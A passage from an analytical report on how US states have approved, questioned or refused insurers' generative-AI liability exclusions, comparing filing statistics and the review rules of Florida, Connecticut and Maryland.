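ZestyAI looked only at filings that states eventually approved, so the roughly 8,900 that drew a formal objection all passed. These filings covered prices for homeowners, personal auto and commercial property insurance, and an unfamiliar liability exclusion could take more or less time. But an open objection letter does not mean that a state has rejected an AI exclusion.

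Regulators may have finished reviewing other filings among the 58%. Some will have closed as "filed", which still lets the insurer use the form, and others as "withdrawn". Some withdrawals are effectively refusals, so the 98% figure probably overstates how easily AI exclusions passed.

An example can show how much the choice of calculation matters. Suppose that of 1,000 filings, 410 are approved and 10 disapproved, in line with Insuraviews' rates, while 90 are withdrawn, 200 are closed as "filed" and 290 are still pending. The last three numbers are invented, but any real set of filings would be divided in some similar way.

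| What the analyst wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all filings that states approved | 410 of 1,000 | 41% |
| Share of all filings that insurers can use | 610 of 1,000 | 61% |
| Approvals as a share of approvals, disapprovals and withdrawals | 410 of 510 | 80% |
| Usable forms as a share of all closed filings | 610 of 710 | 86% |
| Approvals as a share of approvals and disapprovals | 410 of 420 | 98% |

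Wolfe could therefore have reached 80% or more from much the same outcomes that gave Insuraviews 41%, just by leaving out pending filings. That is a reasonable choice for an analyst who wants to know how states decide.

Wolfe also seems to have included older filings. Berkshire Hathaway and Travelers began filing in the autumn of 2025, according to valley.town, so by late April some states had had the exclusions for about six months. Insuraviews counted only forms filed since January. Even if both firms had used the same definitions, Wolfe would probably have found a higher approval rate.

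For the same reasons, regulators did not necessarily refuse the requests outside Wolfe's 80%. If Wolfe's total included pending filings, some of those may have been approved since.

### Exclusions in force

Trades Coverage recorded whether each exclusion was in force, which is different from whether a state approved it. A file-and-use exclusion can be in force without approval, and an approved exclusion may not be in force yet if the insurer chose a later start date. The 1,709 records that were not in force on 31 July could therefore include approved, pending, withdrawn and disapproved exclusions.

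The share in force is 58% (2,369 of 4,078). Coincidentally, 58% of Insuraviews' filings had neither an approval nor a disapproval, which is, if anything, the opposite situation.

Trades Coverage's count is still the most useful of the three for judging how far the exclusions have spread. It is the only one with a published total that is definitely about AI, and it runs three months later than the others. The company took its records from SERFF and Florida's I-File, and found at least one filing in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Like any count of state filings, it leaves out surplus lines insurers.

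Rosanes reports that 3,955 of the 4,078 records (97%) concern types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. These include CGL, umbrella and excess, commercial package, businessowners, and errors and omissions policies. All kinds of businesses buy these policies, so the figure does not mean that insurers singled out small firms or the building trade.

By Trades Coverage's count, insurers filed to use the ISO exclusions most often in February 2026. When the insurance litigator Alana McMullin told Jergler in July that insurers were increasingly filing to use them, the total was still growing, but more slowly than at the February peak.

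"In force" also means that an insurer may use the exclusion in a state, not that its customers' policies include it. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed, according to CSIS. Jergler writes that it may not be clear how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies start to come up for renewal. AI Home Building's *Your Builder's Insurance Covers Fire, Flood, and Collapse* acknowledges that there is no public count of policies that carry the exclusion.

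### Errors in later accounts

The published summaries of Wolfe's work list the three states with the most approvals but do not give the number of states that approved any. They therefore do not support the later claim in LaPorte (2026), *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, that insurers "in all 50 states have won approval" to remove AI from standard liability policies. Trades Coverage found no record from Minnesota, and its records from the other 49 states show only that insurers filed something there.

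LaPorte also cites unnamed "industry estimates" that a large majority of new commercial forms have adopted ISO's exclusion wording. Three weeks later, Verisk's Joe Lam still did not know how many insurers were adopting it. The claim may be a garbled version of the estimate that 82% of property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms of some kind, which does not show how many include this optional endorsement. LaPorte is chief marketing officer at the security company Morphisec, and the article recommends preventive security controls to help businesses remain insurable.

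AI Home Building claims that the 18 largest liability insurers have all filed AI exclusions, with approval rates between 80% and 100%. It attributes the number of insurers to "Industry filings (Joel Morales)" and the approval rates to "State insurance filings", but doesn't name the insurers or the states. The range might come from a breakdown of Wolfe's results by insurer, since 18 insurers with rates of 80% or more would have a combined rate of at least 80%, but this is a guess. The claim has no traceable source, so nobody should rely on it.

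The approval rate does not measure how much cover businesses have lost. valley.town argues that the gap in cover already exists because states approved 80% of the filings. This may well be true for some businesses, but they can only find out by checking their own endorsements.

Rosanes tells brokers that any policy renewed since August 2025 may carry an ISO form or an insurer's own version. August 2025 is probably too early for the ISO forms, which had a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026. A contractor whose policy renewed in October 2025 might have an insurer's own exclusion, but is unlikely to have had CG 40 47 before renewing in October 2026.

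## Why do Florida, Connecticut and Maryland lead the list of approvals?

Florida, Connecticut and Maryland lead the list PYMNTS reported, which ranks states by number of approvals rather than approval rate. A state could top such a list because its reviewers are lenient, but also because it receives more filings, decides faster, or records forms as "approved" where another state records them as "filed". The three states' rules for commercial liability forms differ more than their shared place on the list suggests.

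### Florida lets insurers certify their own forms

Florida gives insurers two routes for a commercial liability endorsement, one of which is to ask for approval. *Filing, approval of forms* (2025), in the Florida Statutes, says the insurer must file the form at least 30 days before using it and allows the Office of Insurance Regulation to extend its review by 15 days. If the office has not acted by then, the form counts as approved. The grounds for disapproval, in section 627.411, include ambiguous or misleading clauses and exceptions that deceptively affect the risk the policy appears to cover. The office can also withdraw an approval for cause.

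Insurers can instead skip approval for most commercial property and casualty forms. Since 2013, *Informational filing of forms* (2025), in the Florida Statutes, has exempted these forms if the insurer submits them through I-File 30 days before use, with a notarized certificate. The insurer's president, chief executive, general counsel or the employee responsible for the filing must certify that every form complies with Florida law. In the certificate's fixed wording, the signer also acknowledges that the office will disapprove a form that turns out not to comply.

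A certified filing doesn't need a reviewer's approval unless the office finds a non-compliant form in it and decides to move it into ordinary review. The review period then starts on the day the office notifies the insurer.

In *Updated Resources for Commercial and Personal Policy Forms*, the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation encourages insurers to certify their filings as a way to get products to market quickly, and supplies checklists to help. An insurer can convert a filing already awaiting approval into a certified one, although the office prefers to finish a review once it has contacted the insurer about it. An insurer that certifies knows the date in advance and does not have to negotiate. Certification is not obviously faster on paper, since both routes involve 30 days.

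A reviewer may therefore have read and accepted an AI exclusion listed as "approved" in Florida, or nobody may have acted on it for 30 or 45 days. If Wolfe's analysts counted certified filings as approvals, it's also possible that only the insurer's own staff checked it.

The published summaries of Wolfe's work don't show whether the count of approvals includes certified filings, which the law exempts from approval. If the count excludes them, Florida's lead is rather odd, since it would mean that many insurers asked for a review they could have avoided. Some may have done so because a general counsel hesitated to certify that a broad new exclusion, which no court has interpreted, complies with all of Florida law. Counting every form that an insurer can use as "approved" would explain Florida's position more simply.

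### Connecticut records forms as effective

In Connecticut, an insurer must file a commercial liability form before issuing it. The text of Section 38a-676 published by the Connecticut General Assembly does not use the word "approval" for these forms. It allows the commissioner to disapprove a form at any time, with reasons. In the early 1980s, the state dropped its requirement to hold a hearing before disapproving a form.

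*Policy form acceptance*, a regulation in the Connecticut Administrative Code, gives the state's insurance department 15 days to check that a filing is complete. Once the department accepts the filing for review, it has 30 days to disapprove the form or record it as effective. It must disapprove a form that breaks the law, is unfair or deceptive, or encourages misrepresentation of the policy.

The regulation does not define "unfair," which may give a reviewer considerable discretion. A reviewer who thought CG 40 47 removed protection that a small contractor reasonably expects might call it unfair even if they found nothing misleading in the text. The insurer could answer that an exclusion is not unfair just because the customer would prefer to be covered.

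The regulation has no deemer provision, so a form is not automatically approved if the regulator delays. But a delay may not stop an insurer from using the form, because the statute only requires insurers to file before issue.

If the department asks for more information, its own 30-day period stops running. The insurer has 30 days to answer and can add up to 60 more by asking in writing. If the insurer never answers, the regulation treats the filing as voluntarily withdrawn. An insurer that cannot defend its wording can therefore let the time run out and have the filing withdrawn instead of disapproved. Any calculation that leaves out withdrawals will overstate Connecticut's approval rate.

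Some commercial forms skip this review. In February 2008 the department began exempting certain commercial filings from initial review to reduce a backlog that had reached 3,500, according to Insurance Journal's *Conn. Exempts Some Insurers’ Form and Rate Filings* (2008). The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin PC-63-01* (2009) extended the exemption to more kinds of insurance. Its list included umbrella and excess policies that follow the terms of the policy beneath them, and others that sit above a policy with limits of at least $1 million. Insurers still had to file these forms, mark them "Exempt" and attach an officer's certificate that they complied with the law, and the department audited a selection. The list did not include primary CGL forms, and the exemption did not cover filings by ISO.

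The department replaced that bulletin in July 2024 and returned all claims-made policies to full review. These policies generally cover only claims reported during the policy period. Insurance Journal's *Claims Made Commercial Lines Filings Now Subject to Scrutiny in Connecticut* (2024) explains that the department had sampled these forms and found that some lacked language the state requires, such as the right to report claims after the policy ends. D&O and E&O policies are usually claims-made, so an AI exclusion like Berkley's should now get a full review in Connecticut.

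Umbrella and excess policies probably matter more to the count, because they accounted for about 40% of the generative AI exclusions Insuraviews found nationally. If the 2024 bulletin still exempts them, Connecticut may be accepting a large share of its AI exclusions on an officer's signature, much as Florida does.

### Maryland requires approval, with a deemer

Maryland comes closest to conventional prior approval. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *§11–206*, a form cannot take effect until 30 working days (about six weeks) after filing, unless the commissioner authorises an earlier date. The commissioner can extend the waiting period by up to 30 more working days. If the commissioner has not disapproved the form by the end of the waiting period, it counts as approved.

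In Maryland, insurers don't have to file forms for an "exempt commercial policyholder". Such a customer must pay at least $25,000 a year in commercial premiums and meet two other tests, such as having annual revenue above $5 million or employing at least 25 people full time. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that the insurer has not filed the wording. An insurer that wanted to exclude AI only for these customers would not appear in Maryland's count.

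Maryland also lists grounds for refusing a form, including ambiguous and misleading clauses, but these do not apply to CGL endorsements. The Maryland Code's *Disapproval of forms* (2013) applies them to forms filed under section 12-203, which, according to the text on FindLaw, covers only life insurance, health insurance and annuities.

Section 11-208 is the relevant Maryland provision for a CGL endorsement. In the version Justia published as *Maryland Insurance Section 11-208*, the commissioner can disapprove a filing that does not meet the subtitle's requirements, and must specify how it falls short. The only test the section spells out is that prices may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A reviewer who thinks an AI exclusion is too broad would have to find a legal basis for refusing it outside this section.

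Outsiders have more of a role in Maryland. Any aggrieved person other than the filer can ask the commissioner for a hearing on a form, including one already in use. If the complaint is in good faith and the grounds justify it, the commissioner must hold the hearing within 30 days. A contractor whose insurer had filed CG 40 47 could request a hearing. It would not help with a claim under an existing policy, because under the Maryland Code's *Insurance § 11-208* an order against a form does not affect policies issued before the order's deadline.

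Maryland's public files may be the most useful of the three for learning why insurers want the exclusion. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *General Filing Requirements for Property and Casualty Insurers*, revised in January 2026, asks insurers to explain the purpose of any new form. They must also state whether a change to an existing form broadens or narrows coverage. The public can inspect a filing and its supporting information as soon as the insurer submits it. Florida's certificate, by contrast, may contain only the prescribed statement.

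### Does speed explain the lead?

Maryland is one of about 30 states that require prior approval for commercial forms, so that rule alone cannot explain why it is among the leaders. The three leading states do not share an unusual rule either. Florida allows self-certification, Connecticut may allow it for some policies, and Maryland does not allow it for filed forms.

Florida, Connecticut and Maryland all set fairly short deadlines. Suppose an insurer submits a complete filing of CG 40 47 in each state on 3 November 2025, and it raises no questions.

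| State | When the first review period ends | If the department extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 3 December 2025 | 18 December 2025, on the approval route |
| Connecticut | 18 December 2025 at the latest | no general extension, but questions stop the clock |
| Maryland | mid-December 2025 | early February 2026 |

Timing matters because insurers filed most heavily in February, and Wolfe's figures became public on 23 April 2026. In any of these three states, an exclusion filed on the last working day of February could have finished its first review period by mid-April. A state that took three months would still have been reviewing it when the figures came out.

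ZestyAI's study of approved rate filings found wide differences between states. Insurance Edge (2026) reports that a change cleared in less than a day in Wisconsin but took a median of 252 days in California. Regulators sent more than 35,000 objection letters in a year, about four for each filing that drew any. Insurance Journal's *Regulator Objections Quantified* (2026) reports that approval times depended more on the state than on the type of insurance.

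Price filings are only a rough guide to how regulators review liability forms, because they can require actuarial evidence that a one-page exclusion does not. Commercial property filings also drew objections less often (34.3%) than homeowners' filings (53.2%), which suggests that business insurance filings may get through review more easily even in slow states. Still, an AI exclusion filed on 1 October 2025 that took 252 days would not have been approved until 10 June 2026, well after Wolfe's count.

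Review speed is therefore a good reason to expect few approvals from California in April, but it explains the lead of Florida, Connecticut and Maryland less well. Many other states also have 30-day deadlines, and Wisconsin is apparently faster than any of them.

### Do more companies or duplicate filings explain it?

Florida's high count is not surprising, because it is one of the country's largest insurance markets. Market size does not explain Connecticut's count, since the state is much smaller than Texas, New York or California. Connecticut is a traditional centre of the insurance industry, and W. R. Berkley has its headquarters there, but a head office does not by itself give an insurer more forms to file in that state, because insurers have to file wherever they sell policies.

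Duplicate filings could affect the ranking if companies in the same group filed separately in these three states and jointly elsewhere. Under Maryland's rules, they have little reason to file separately. A group can list all its companies on one filing, and if they submit identical forms, Maryland charges them a single fee of $125 per form, up to $1,000.

If Wolfe counted companies instead of filings, one Maryland filing for ten companies would count as ten approvals. But this would raise the total in every state that accepts joint filings, so it would not put Maryland ahead. Clerical mistakes also add a few records, because an insurer that lists the wrong company on a Maryland filing and notices while the filing is open must withdraw it and submit it again.

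ISO's role may matter more than either of these. Maryland law lets an insurer meet its filing obligation by authorising a rating organisation, such as ISO, to file for it. Florida also accepts forms filed on an insurer's behalf. Insurers that rely on ISO may leave no record of their own.

A high count could therefore mean that more insurers in that state needed to make their own filings. This might happen where ISO's package was delayed, since insurers that did not want to wait would have a reason to file their own exclusions. The published accounts do not name the jurisdictions still holding up the package in April 2026, so it is unclear whether Florida, Connecticut or Maryland was among them.

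### How much depends on the word "approved"?

States can treat an exclusion equally favorably and still have very different numbers of approvals. Suppose 50 insurers file an AI exclusion in Maryland, Wisconsin and Georgia on 2 February 2026. No reviewer objects to it, and Georgia's reviewers take all the time they have.

| State | Rule | Position on 23 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 30 working days, then the form counts as approved | 50 approved |
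| Wisconsin | insurer certifies the form and may use it after 30 days | 50 "filed", all usable |
| Georgia | up to 90 days, which the commissioner can extend by another 90 | 50 pending |

A count of approvals would show Maryland with 50 more than either Florida or Connecticut. Businesses in Wisconsin would be just as exposed to the exclusion, and businesses in Georgia might be just as exposed within a few weeks.

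This probably explains why some states with light regulation are not at the top of the list. A search for "approved" could miss Wisconsin's forms and the forms that Indiana and Missouri receive for information only.

Connecticut complicates the explanation because its regulation provides for a "Recorded Effective" stamp. To include Connecticut among the leaders, Wolfe must have either counted that stamp as an approval or found that the department uses a different label in SERFF. If it counted the stamp, Wolfe was translating each state's terms into its own categories and may also have counted Florida's certified filings as approvals. That would make it harder to explain why Wisconsin's "filed" forms did not count.

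Labels and timing are the best-supported explanations, but they mostly explain why other states are missing from the top of the list. Florida's large market and a filing route that avoids prior review are probably enough to explain its position. The rules don't explain why Maryland had more approvals than other prior-approval states with similar deadlines, or why Connecticut had more than states several times its size.

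The order may also depend on a small number of filings. If the ranking covers only the three insurance groups that PYMNTS names, Connecticut could have moved up several places just because one of them filed separately for each of its companies there. A table of Wolfe's filings by state, insurer and outcome would show whether this happened.

### What have the three departments published?

Connecticut's insurance department does not appear to have published a position on AI exclusions. Its *Property & Casualty (PC) Bulletins* page lists notices since 1990, none of them about AI exclusions. The latest is from July 2025, the month ISO published its forms. The department's *Commercial Lines* page links to guidelines for reviewing mold coverage but not to any for AI.

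Connecticut has issued guidance on a wave of exclusions before. On 3 January 2002, less than four months after the September 11 attacks, its insurance department published a bulletin on how to file terrorism exclusions. The department may have thought its ordinary rules were enough for AI exclusions, or it may have given insurers its views in objection letters.

Florida's notice on commercial forms and Maryland's filing instructions do not mention AI either. Maryland revised its instructions in January 2026, just as the first exclusions were taking effect. According to the NAIC, Connecticut and Maryland adopted bulletins in 2024 on insurers' own use of AI, but those do not address what policies exclude.

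### Why are there no records from Minnesota?

Trades Coverage found at least one generative AI exclusion in every state except Minnesota, and Rosanes does not explain why Minnesota had none. The 4,078 records average about 82 for each of the other 49 states and the District of Columbia. Minnesota's zero is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since the largest filers sell insurance nationwide.

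If Minnesota had refused every AI exclusion, Trades Coverage should still have found records of the filings, because its total includes exclusions that are not in force. Insurers might not have filed if they knew the department would object, but it would be surprising if none had tried, and the trade press would probably have covered a ban that effective.

An exemption from filing would be a better legal explanation, but it doesn't fit the other states very well. Massachusetts and South Dakota exempt commercial forms from filing, but Trades Coverage found at least one record in each. Insurers there may have filed anyway, or filed exclusions for policies outside the exemption.

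The most likely explanation is therefore a gap in the data. Minnesota might release less of its filings through SERFF's public search, or release them later, or Trades Coverage's search might have missed them. Searching Minnesota's public filings for "CG 40 47" would be a simple first check. Insuraviews could provide another because, according to Big “I”, it collects filings from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Until someone checks, brokers should not assume that Minnesota policies are free of AI exclusions.

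## On what grounds were filings approved, changed or refused?

States rarely explain why they approved an AI exclusion, since a reviewer who accepts a form only has to send a notice. Readers have to infer the grounds from the legal test, the explanation the insurer sent with the form, and any objection letters.

The legal test shows only what a reviewer could have considered, which may be very little for a CGL endorsement in Maryland. The reviewer read the insurer's explanation but may have decided on other grounds. An objection letter is more useful because it states the reviewer's own concern, but there is no letter if nobody questioned the form. If a form became usable under a deemer, there may be no grounds to find because nobody made a decision.

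A state checklist gives some idea of how the legal test works day to day. Minnesota Insurance Division's *Professional Liability Requirements* (2025) sets each requirement beside the statute or rule behind it. The insurer fills in the page where its form meets the requirement, or explains why it doesn't. The early items include the company's name, officers' signatures and a ban on bracketed text that the insurer could vary later. An AI exclusion could pass all of these however broad it was. (Minnesota requires insurers to file professional liability forms only if they underwrite people individually. That might explain why Trades Coverage found no E&O exclusions there, but not why it found no CGL ones.)

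### What insurers said in favour of the exclusions

In its Illinois filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said the possibility of events leading to claims would "likely increase over time", PYMNTS reports, citing the Financial Times.

This is a weak argument for approving a form, though a sensible reason to worry about AI. Regulators usually refuse a form because its wording is illegal, ambiguous or misleading, and a growing risk has no bearing on any of those grounds. Insurers can also respond to a growing risk by charging more. AI being "wide-ranging" can even count against AIG, because the more widely businesses use a technology, the more cover they lose when an insurer excludes it.

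Insurers have a better argument, which is that AI could cause many losses at once. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims that all stem from the same AI provider's mistake. Insurance works by pooling risks that mostly cause losses at different times. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, a fault in it could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

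Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives a smaller example. A badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Lyons considers the exclusions a rational response to this uncertainty, since insurers have little loss history to price from.

Kalinich's scenario is more convincing than Lyons's. A CGL policy caps what the insurer pays one manufacturer for defective products in a year, and a badly set conventional machine can also ruin a whole run. Lyons's example also involves a camera that sorts good units from bad ones, which is not generative AI in the ordinary sense, so ISO's exclusion might not apply to it. Neither Kalinich nor Lyons was addressing regulators, so it is unclear how far insurers relied on this argument in their filings.

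Insurers also point to lawsuits. The Decoder mentions Wolf River Electric, which sued Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in an AI-generated overview, and a court order that made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had invented. Only Wolf River's case resembles a CGL claim, because defamation falls under Coverage B. The Air Canada passenger lost only money, which a CGL policy would not have covered even without an exclusion.

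Verisk has publicly defended the ISO forms on the basis of their definition, telling Big “I” that it had drawn on "existing definitions provided by government sources and NAIC definitions". This defence is useful with state insurance departments because they would find it awkward to call the language of the NAIC, their own association, vague.

However, ISO's definition includes "responses", the word that makes the scope of its exclusion so uncertain, and the NAIC's does not. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on insurers' use of AI describes generative AI as systems that generate content, such as text, images, sounds or video, that resembles existing content without directly copying it. In National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, Verisk describes the form as an exclusion that "lasers out" its target, insurance slang for removing one specific risk from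 a policy. A definition limited to content would fit that description better.

Joe Lam of Verisk told Insurance Journal (2026) that underwriters who cannot use exclusions may refuse to insure a business at all. This is the argument most likely to appeal to a regulator, because a department wants local businesses to be able to find cover, even if that is not part of the legal test for a form. If Lam is right, businesses that use a lot of AI should have had more trouble buying general liability cover in the places that still had not approved ISO's package in April 2026.

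### Four reasons for rejection

The Insuraviews presenters listed four reasons why states had rejected AI exclusions, which Big “I” passed on to insurance agents:

- overly broad wording
- missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI
- wording that removes the insurer's duty to defend
- conflicts with emerging state AI laws

The Big “I” summary does not identify the states or insurers involved, or the number of filings each reason applied to. If states disapproved fewer than 15 AI exclusions in the period, some of these reasons may come from one or two filings. The presenters may also have used "rejections" to include objections that insurers later resolved.

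To see what each reason might mean in practice, suppose Lyons's production line makes space heaters. Its vision system passes a batch with loose wiring, one heater starts a fire, and the homeowner sues the manufacturer, whose CGL policy includes CG 40 47.

Under a broad AI exclusion, if an AI fails to catch loose wiring in a heater before it leaves the factory and the wiring starts a fire, the insurer can argue that the damage arose out of AI, even though an assembly worker made the original mistake. In *The New AI Coverage Fight*, Shumaker expects disputes like this to depend on whether the AI was connected closely enough to the harm. Shumaker points out that a business can at least identify what is excluded if the exclusion applies only to a generative system's output. An Insuraviews presenter warned that the wording in some filings could amount to "a total exclusion for any loss where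 AI played a role".

Berkley's wording gives a reviewer more to object to. A company could lose D&O or E&O cover because of AI software a supplier used, or because of what the company said about AI. National Mortgage News notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department have penalised companies for claiming to use AI when they did not. A reviewer could fairly ask why an exclusion aimed at the dangers of AI should apply to a company that does not use AI.

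Insurers can write narrower exclusions than this. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, covers some AI-enhanced software but has declined to cover risks from large language models, according to PYMNTS. The Insuraviews presenters expect AI exclusions to split into two types: blanket exclusions, and exclusions that restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and the insurer can audit. With the second type, the heater manufacturer could keep its cover by declaring the vision system. That would address much of the objection that the exclusions are too broad, though it would suit a factory with good records better than a contractor who occasionally asks a chatbot for an estimate.

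**Definitions.** An exclusion can take effect even if the policy doesn't define its terms. Courts normally use a dictionary or common usage instead, Big “I” explains, so a judge may have to decide the policy's scope after the customer has bought it. A reviewer who asks for a definition is asking the insurer to make that scope clear before the sale.

ISO's form contains a definition, so one could object only that the definition is inadequate. In the heater claim, for example, the manufacturer's cover could depend on whether a verdict of "pass" counts as a "response", which is unclear from the form.

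Some insurers' definitions name large language models, image generators and autonomous agents. If such a list is complete, a camera that only flags faulty heaters probably falls outside it. Big “I” distinguishes a chatbot, which provides information, from an agent, which has broad access to a company's systems and works more like a digital employee. A vision system that also stopped the production line and reordered parts might therefore count as an autonomous agent.

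Breadth and poor definition are hard to separate, so two reviewers could object to the same clause and record different reasons. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* reports that broad AI exclusions in management liability and professional indemnity policies often lack "meaningful definitions", and it cites Berkley's as an example. But Bretschneider, the interviewee who raises Berkley's exclusion, complains that it has "an extremely broad definition".

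A CGL insurer normally has a duty to defend the policyholder, which means paying for its lawyers, as well as a duty to pay any damages. The duty to defend is broader because the insurer has to act before anyone knows whether the claim is true. According to Policyholder Pulse, if any claim in a lawsuit is potentially covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit.

The homeowner would probably allege both that workers wired the heater badly and that the manufacturer relied on a faulty AI inspection. Even if CG 40 47 excluded the allegation about the inspection, the one about the wiring might still be covered, and the insurer would have to defend both. But if an exclusion said the insurer had no duty to defend *any suit* involving AI, one sentence about the vision system in the homeowner's complaint could leave the manufacturer paying for its entire defence. Regulators could understandably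 regard such wording as an "overreach", the word Big "I" uses.

ISO's operative line doesn't mention a duty to defend. It says only that the insurance "does not apply to" the excluded injury, and it doesn't change the policy's ordinary defence provisions. Berkley's wording, which National Law Review reproduces, says the insurer is not liable "to make payment" for "Loss" on account of an excluded claim. It doesn't mention a duty to defend either, but D&O policies often count legal costs as part of the loss, so the effect may be similar to removing that duty. Big "I"'s phrase, "No duty to defend language", could also mean that a filing lacked language on the duty to defend, but the word "Overreach" makes that reading less likely.

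**State AI laws.** *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump warned them not to and while Congress had stalled. In October, New York was enacting wider restrictions on companion chatbots to protect children (Levy, 2026, *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids*). The New York restrictions came too late to explain rejections that Insuraviews had found by April, but they show the kind of law involved.

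It is not obvious how an insurance exclusion would conflict with a law like New York's, which regulates how companies' chatbots may behave. If a company breaks that law and a family sues, CG 40 47 may leave the company without coverage, but an insurer does not generally have to cover every liability that a legislature creates. A conflict would require something more, such as a law requiring companies to insure their AI systems. A reviewer might also object if the policy and the state's law defined AI differently, though that objection would be to the definition.

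A new AI law can lead an insurer to write an exclusion and also give a regulator a reason to question it. The Insuraviews presenters said state AI laws were among the rules forcing insurers to update their forms, and that compliance now drove filings as much as past losses did.

The objections about breadth and definitions could apply to ISO's wording, but the objection about the duty to defend apparently does not. If states did refuse only a few filings, many of the refusals probably involved wording insurers wrote themselves. This is a guess, because the public summaries don't identify the forms.

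### Withdrawals are not refusals

Philadelphia Insurance made two AI exclusion filings in California and withdrew one, calling it duplicative. If that is right, the withdrawal is not evidence of California's view of AI exclusions, and it would be wrong to count it as a refusal. If California approved the other filing, a simple count would show a 50% approval rate, even though the insurer got everything it wanted.

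Another US carrier reportedly withdrew its AI exclusions after brokers objected. Brokers sell the policies and can move their clients to a competitor, which state reviewers cannot do. Alana McMullin, an insurance litigator, told Insurance Journal that market pressure gives insurers a reason to hesitate, because aggressive exclusions may make their policies less attractive.

A public record might list both of these filings as "withdrawn", as it would a filing that an insurer pulled because it expected a refusal. If the state publishes the correspondence, readers may be able to tell why the insurer withdrew the filing. But a broker's complaint to an insurer would not normally be in the state's file.

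### Did regulators get any wording changed?

The public evidence that regulators have made insurers change AI exclusions is second-hand. Insuraviews' list suggests that some reviewers wanted narrower wording or better definitions. Some insurers probably complied, since many objections end with the insurer doing so. But the published accounts do not quote an objection letter or compare an insurer's original wording with a revised version.

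Weak evidence suggests that substantial changes were uncommon. Big “I” writes that the presenters "do not rule out" future demands from regulators for more specific language. They probably would not have said this if they had already seen many such demands by April.

Insurers also have practical reasons to resist changes. Milliman notes that a company may already have programmed a form into its systems when a department asks for changes, and then has to update and retest it. An insurer that sells in 40 states might rather go without the exclusion in one state than maintain a special version there.

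The closest documented change concerns a different part of ISO's package. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) lists an amended endorsement on the definition of personal and advertising injury alongside the AI exclusions. ISO later planned to withdraw an endorsement on that subject in states where the package was stalled, evidently to help get the remaining forms approved. This is weak evidence that the AI exclusions were not the main obstacle in those states, though regulators could have had concerns about several forms at once.

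### Two readings of a refusal rate below 1%

The presenters from Insuraviews, a company that collects and analyses filings, think the low disapproval rate shows that regulators regard AI exclusions as "a standard risk management tool rather than a restriction of coverage". This is the company's view, not a regulator's statement. Taken literally, it can't be right, because an exclusion restricts coverage.

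More charitably, regulators might see nothing unusual in CG 40 47, because insurers have long excluded risks that they find hard to price, such as war and pollution. Lyons compares AI to hacking, which insurers began excluding from standard policies about twenty years ago while a separate market in cyber insurance grew. The comparison is weaker for small builders. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no product from an admitted insurer that replaces the AI cover contractors lose.

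The other reading is that regulators review these filings lightly. Florida lets insurers certify their own forms, many states treat a form as approved if the regulator doesn't act by a deadline, and some don't require insurers to file commercial forms at all. Under these rules, an exclusion can reach customers without anyone at the insurance department considering it.

A low disapproval rate can result from limits in the law as well as from careless review. A reviewer in Maryland could study CG 40 47 closely, conclude that it was bad for small businesses, and still find no legal ground to refuse it. Anyone who wants stricter review would need to know the cause, because more staff would help with inattention, but only a change in the law would allow that reviewer to refuse the form.

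The refusal rate alone cannot answer the question, because insurers can amend or withdraw a form before a state refuses it. The filings themselves could be better evidence.

| What to look for in the filings | If regulators consider the exclusions ordinary | If review is light |
|---|---|---|
| Objection letters | some questions about scope or definitions, which insurers answer | few letters, or mostly letters about form numbers and fees |
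| Approval dates in states with deemers | spread out before the deadline | bunched on the day the deemer takes effect |
| Berkley's wording and ISO's in the same state | reviewers question Berkley's more often | both pass equally easily |
| Other new exclusions in the same states | states refuse them more often than AI exclusions | states refuse them about as rarely |

Insuraviews may already have the data to compare the disapproval rate for AI exclusions with the rate for other exclusions, since it counted 554 exclusions for PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals, in the first few months of 2026. The presenter said that new kinds of form usually meet "a much higher disapproval rate", though Big “I”'s account gives no figure for the usual rate. If that is true in the same states, it is the best public evidence that regulators have no objection to AI exclusions, because it would mean these departments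 do refuse new forms when they find a problem.

Copies of ISO's wording complicate any such comparison. Once a department has reviewed CG 40 47 in ISO's own filing, it has little reason to review the wording again when another insurer adopts it. Quick approval of the later filing would look like light review even if the department had spent weeks on the original. The most informative records are therefore ISO's own filing in each state and the first filing of each wording that an insurer wrote itself.

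## What does an approval change for policyholders and courts?

An approval lets an insurer use an AI exclusion but does not require it to. AIG told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, but approval would let it do so later, PYMNTS reports. Its customers could then lose cover at renewal without a new public filing beforehand.

The number of policies that carry an AI exclusion is still unknown. In July, even Verisk's Joe Lam could not tell Jergler how many insurers were adopting the ISO forms. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on Trades Coverage's count of records in force, but one record could correspond to no policies or to tens of thousands. The filing data therefore cannot confirm the headline, though it may well be true, because one large insurer could reach thousands of policies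 by attaching the form to a fraction of its small-business accounts.

At least some policies exclude AI. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes an exclusion from a real policy for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the 'insured'". The clause also refers to a "wrongful act", a term more common in professional or management liability policies than in CGL policies. The exclusion requires an even looser link to AI than ISO's wording, but it applies only to the policyholder's own use, so a supplier's chatbot would not trigger it.

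Haynes Boone says buyers may be able to negotiate AI exclusion wording. With an ISO endorsement, the easiest request is for the insurer to leave it off. An admitted insurer that rewrites the clause for one customer may have to file the new version, depending on the state.

### What a business might miss

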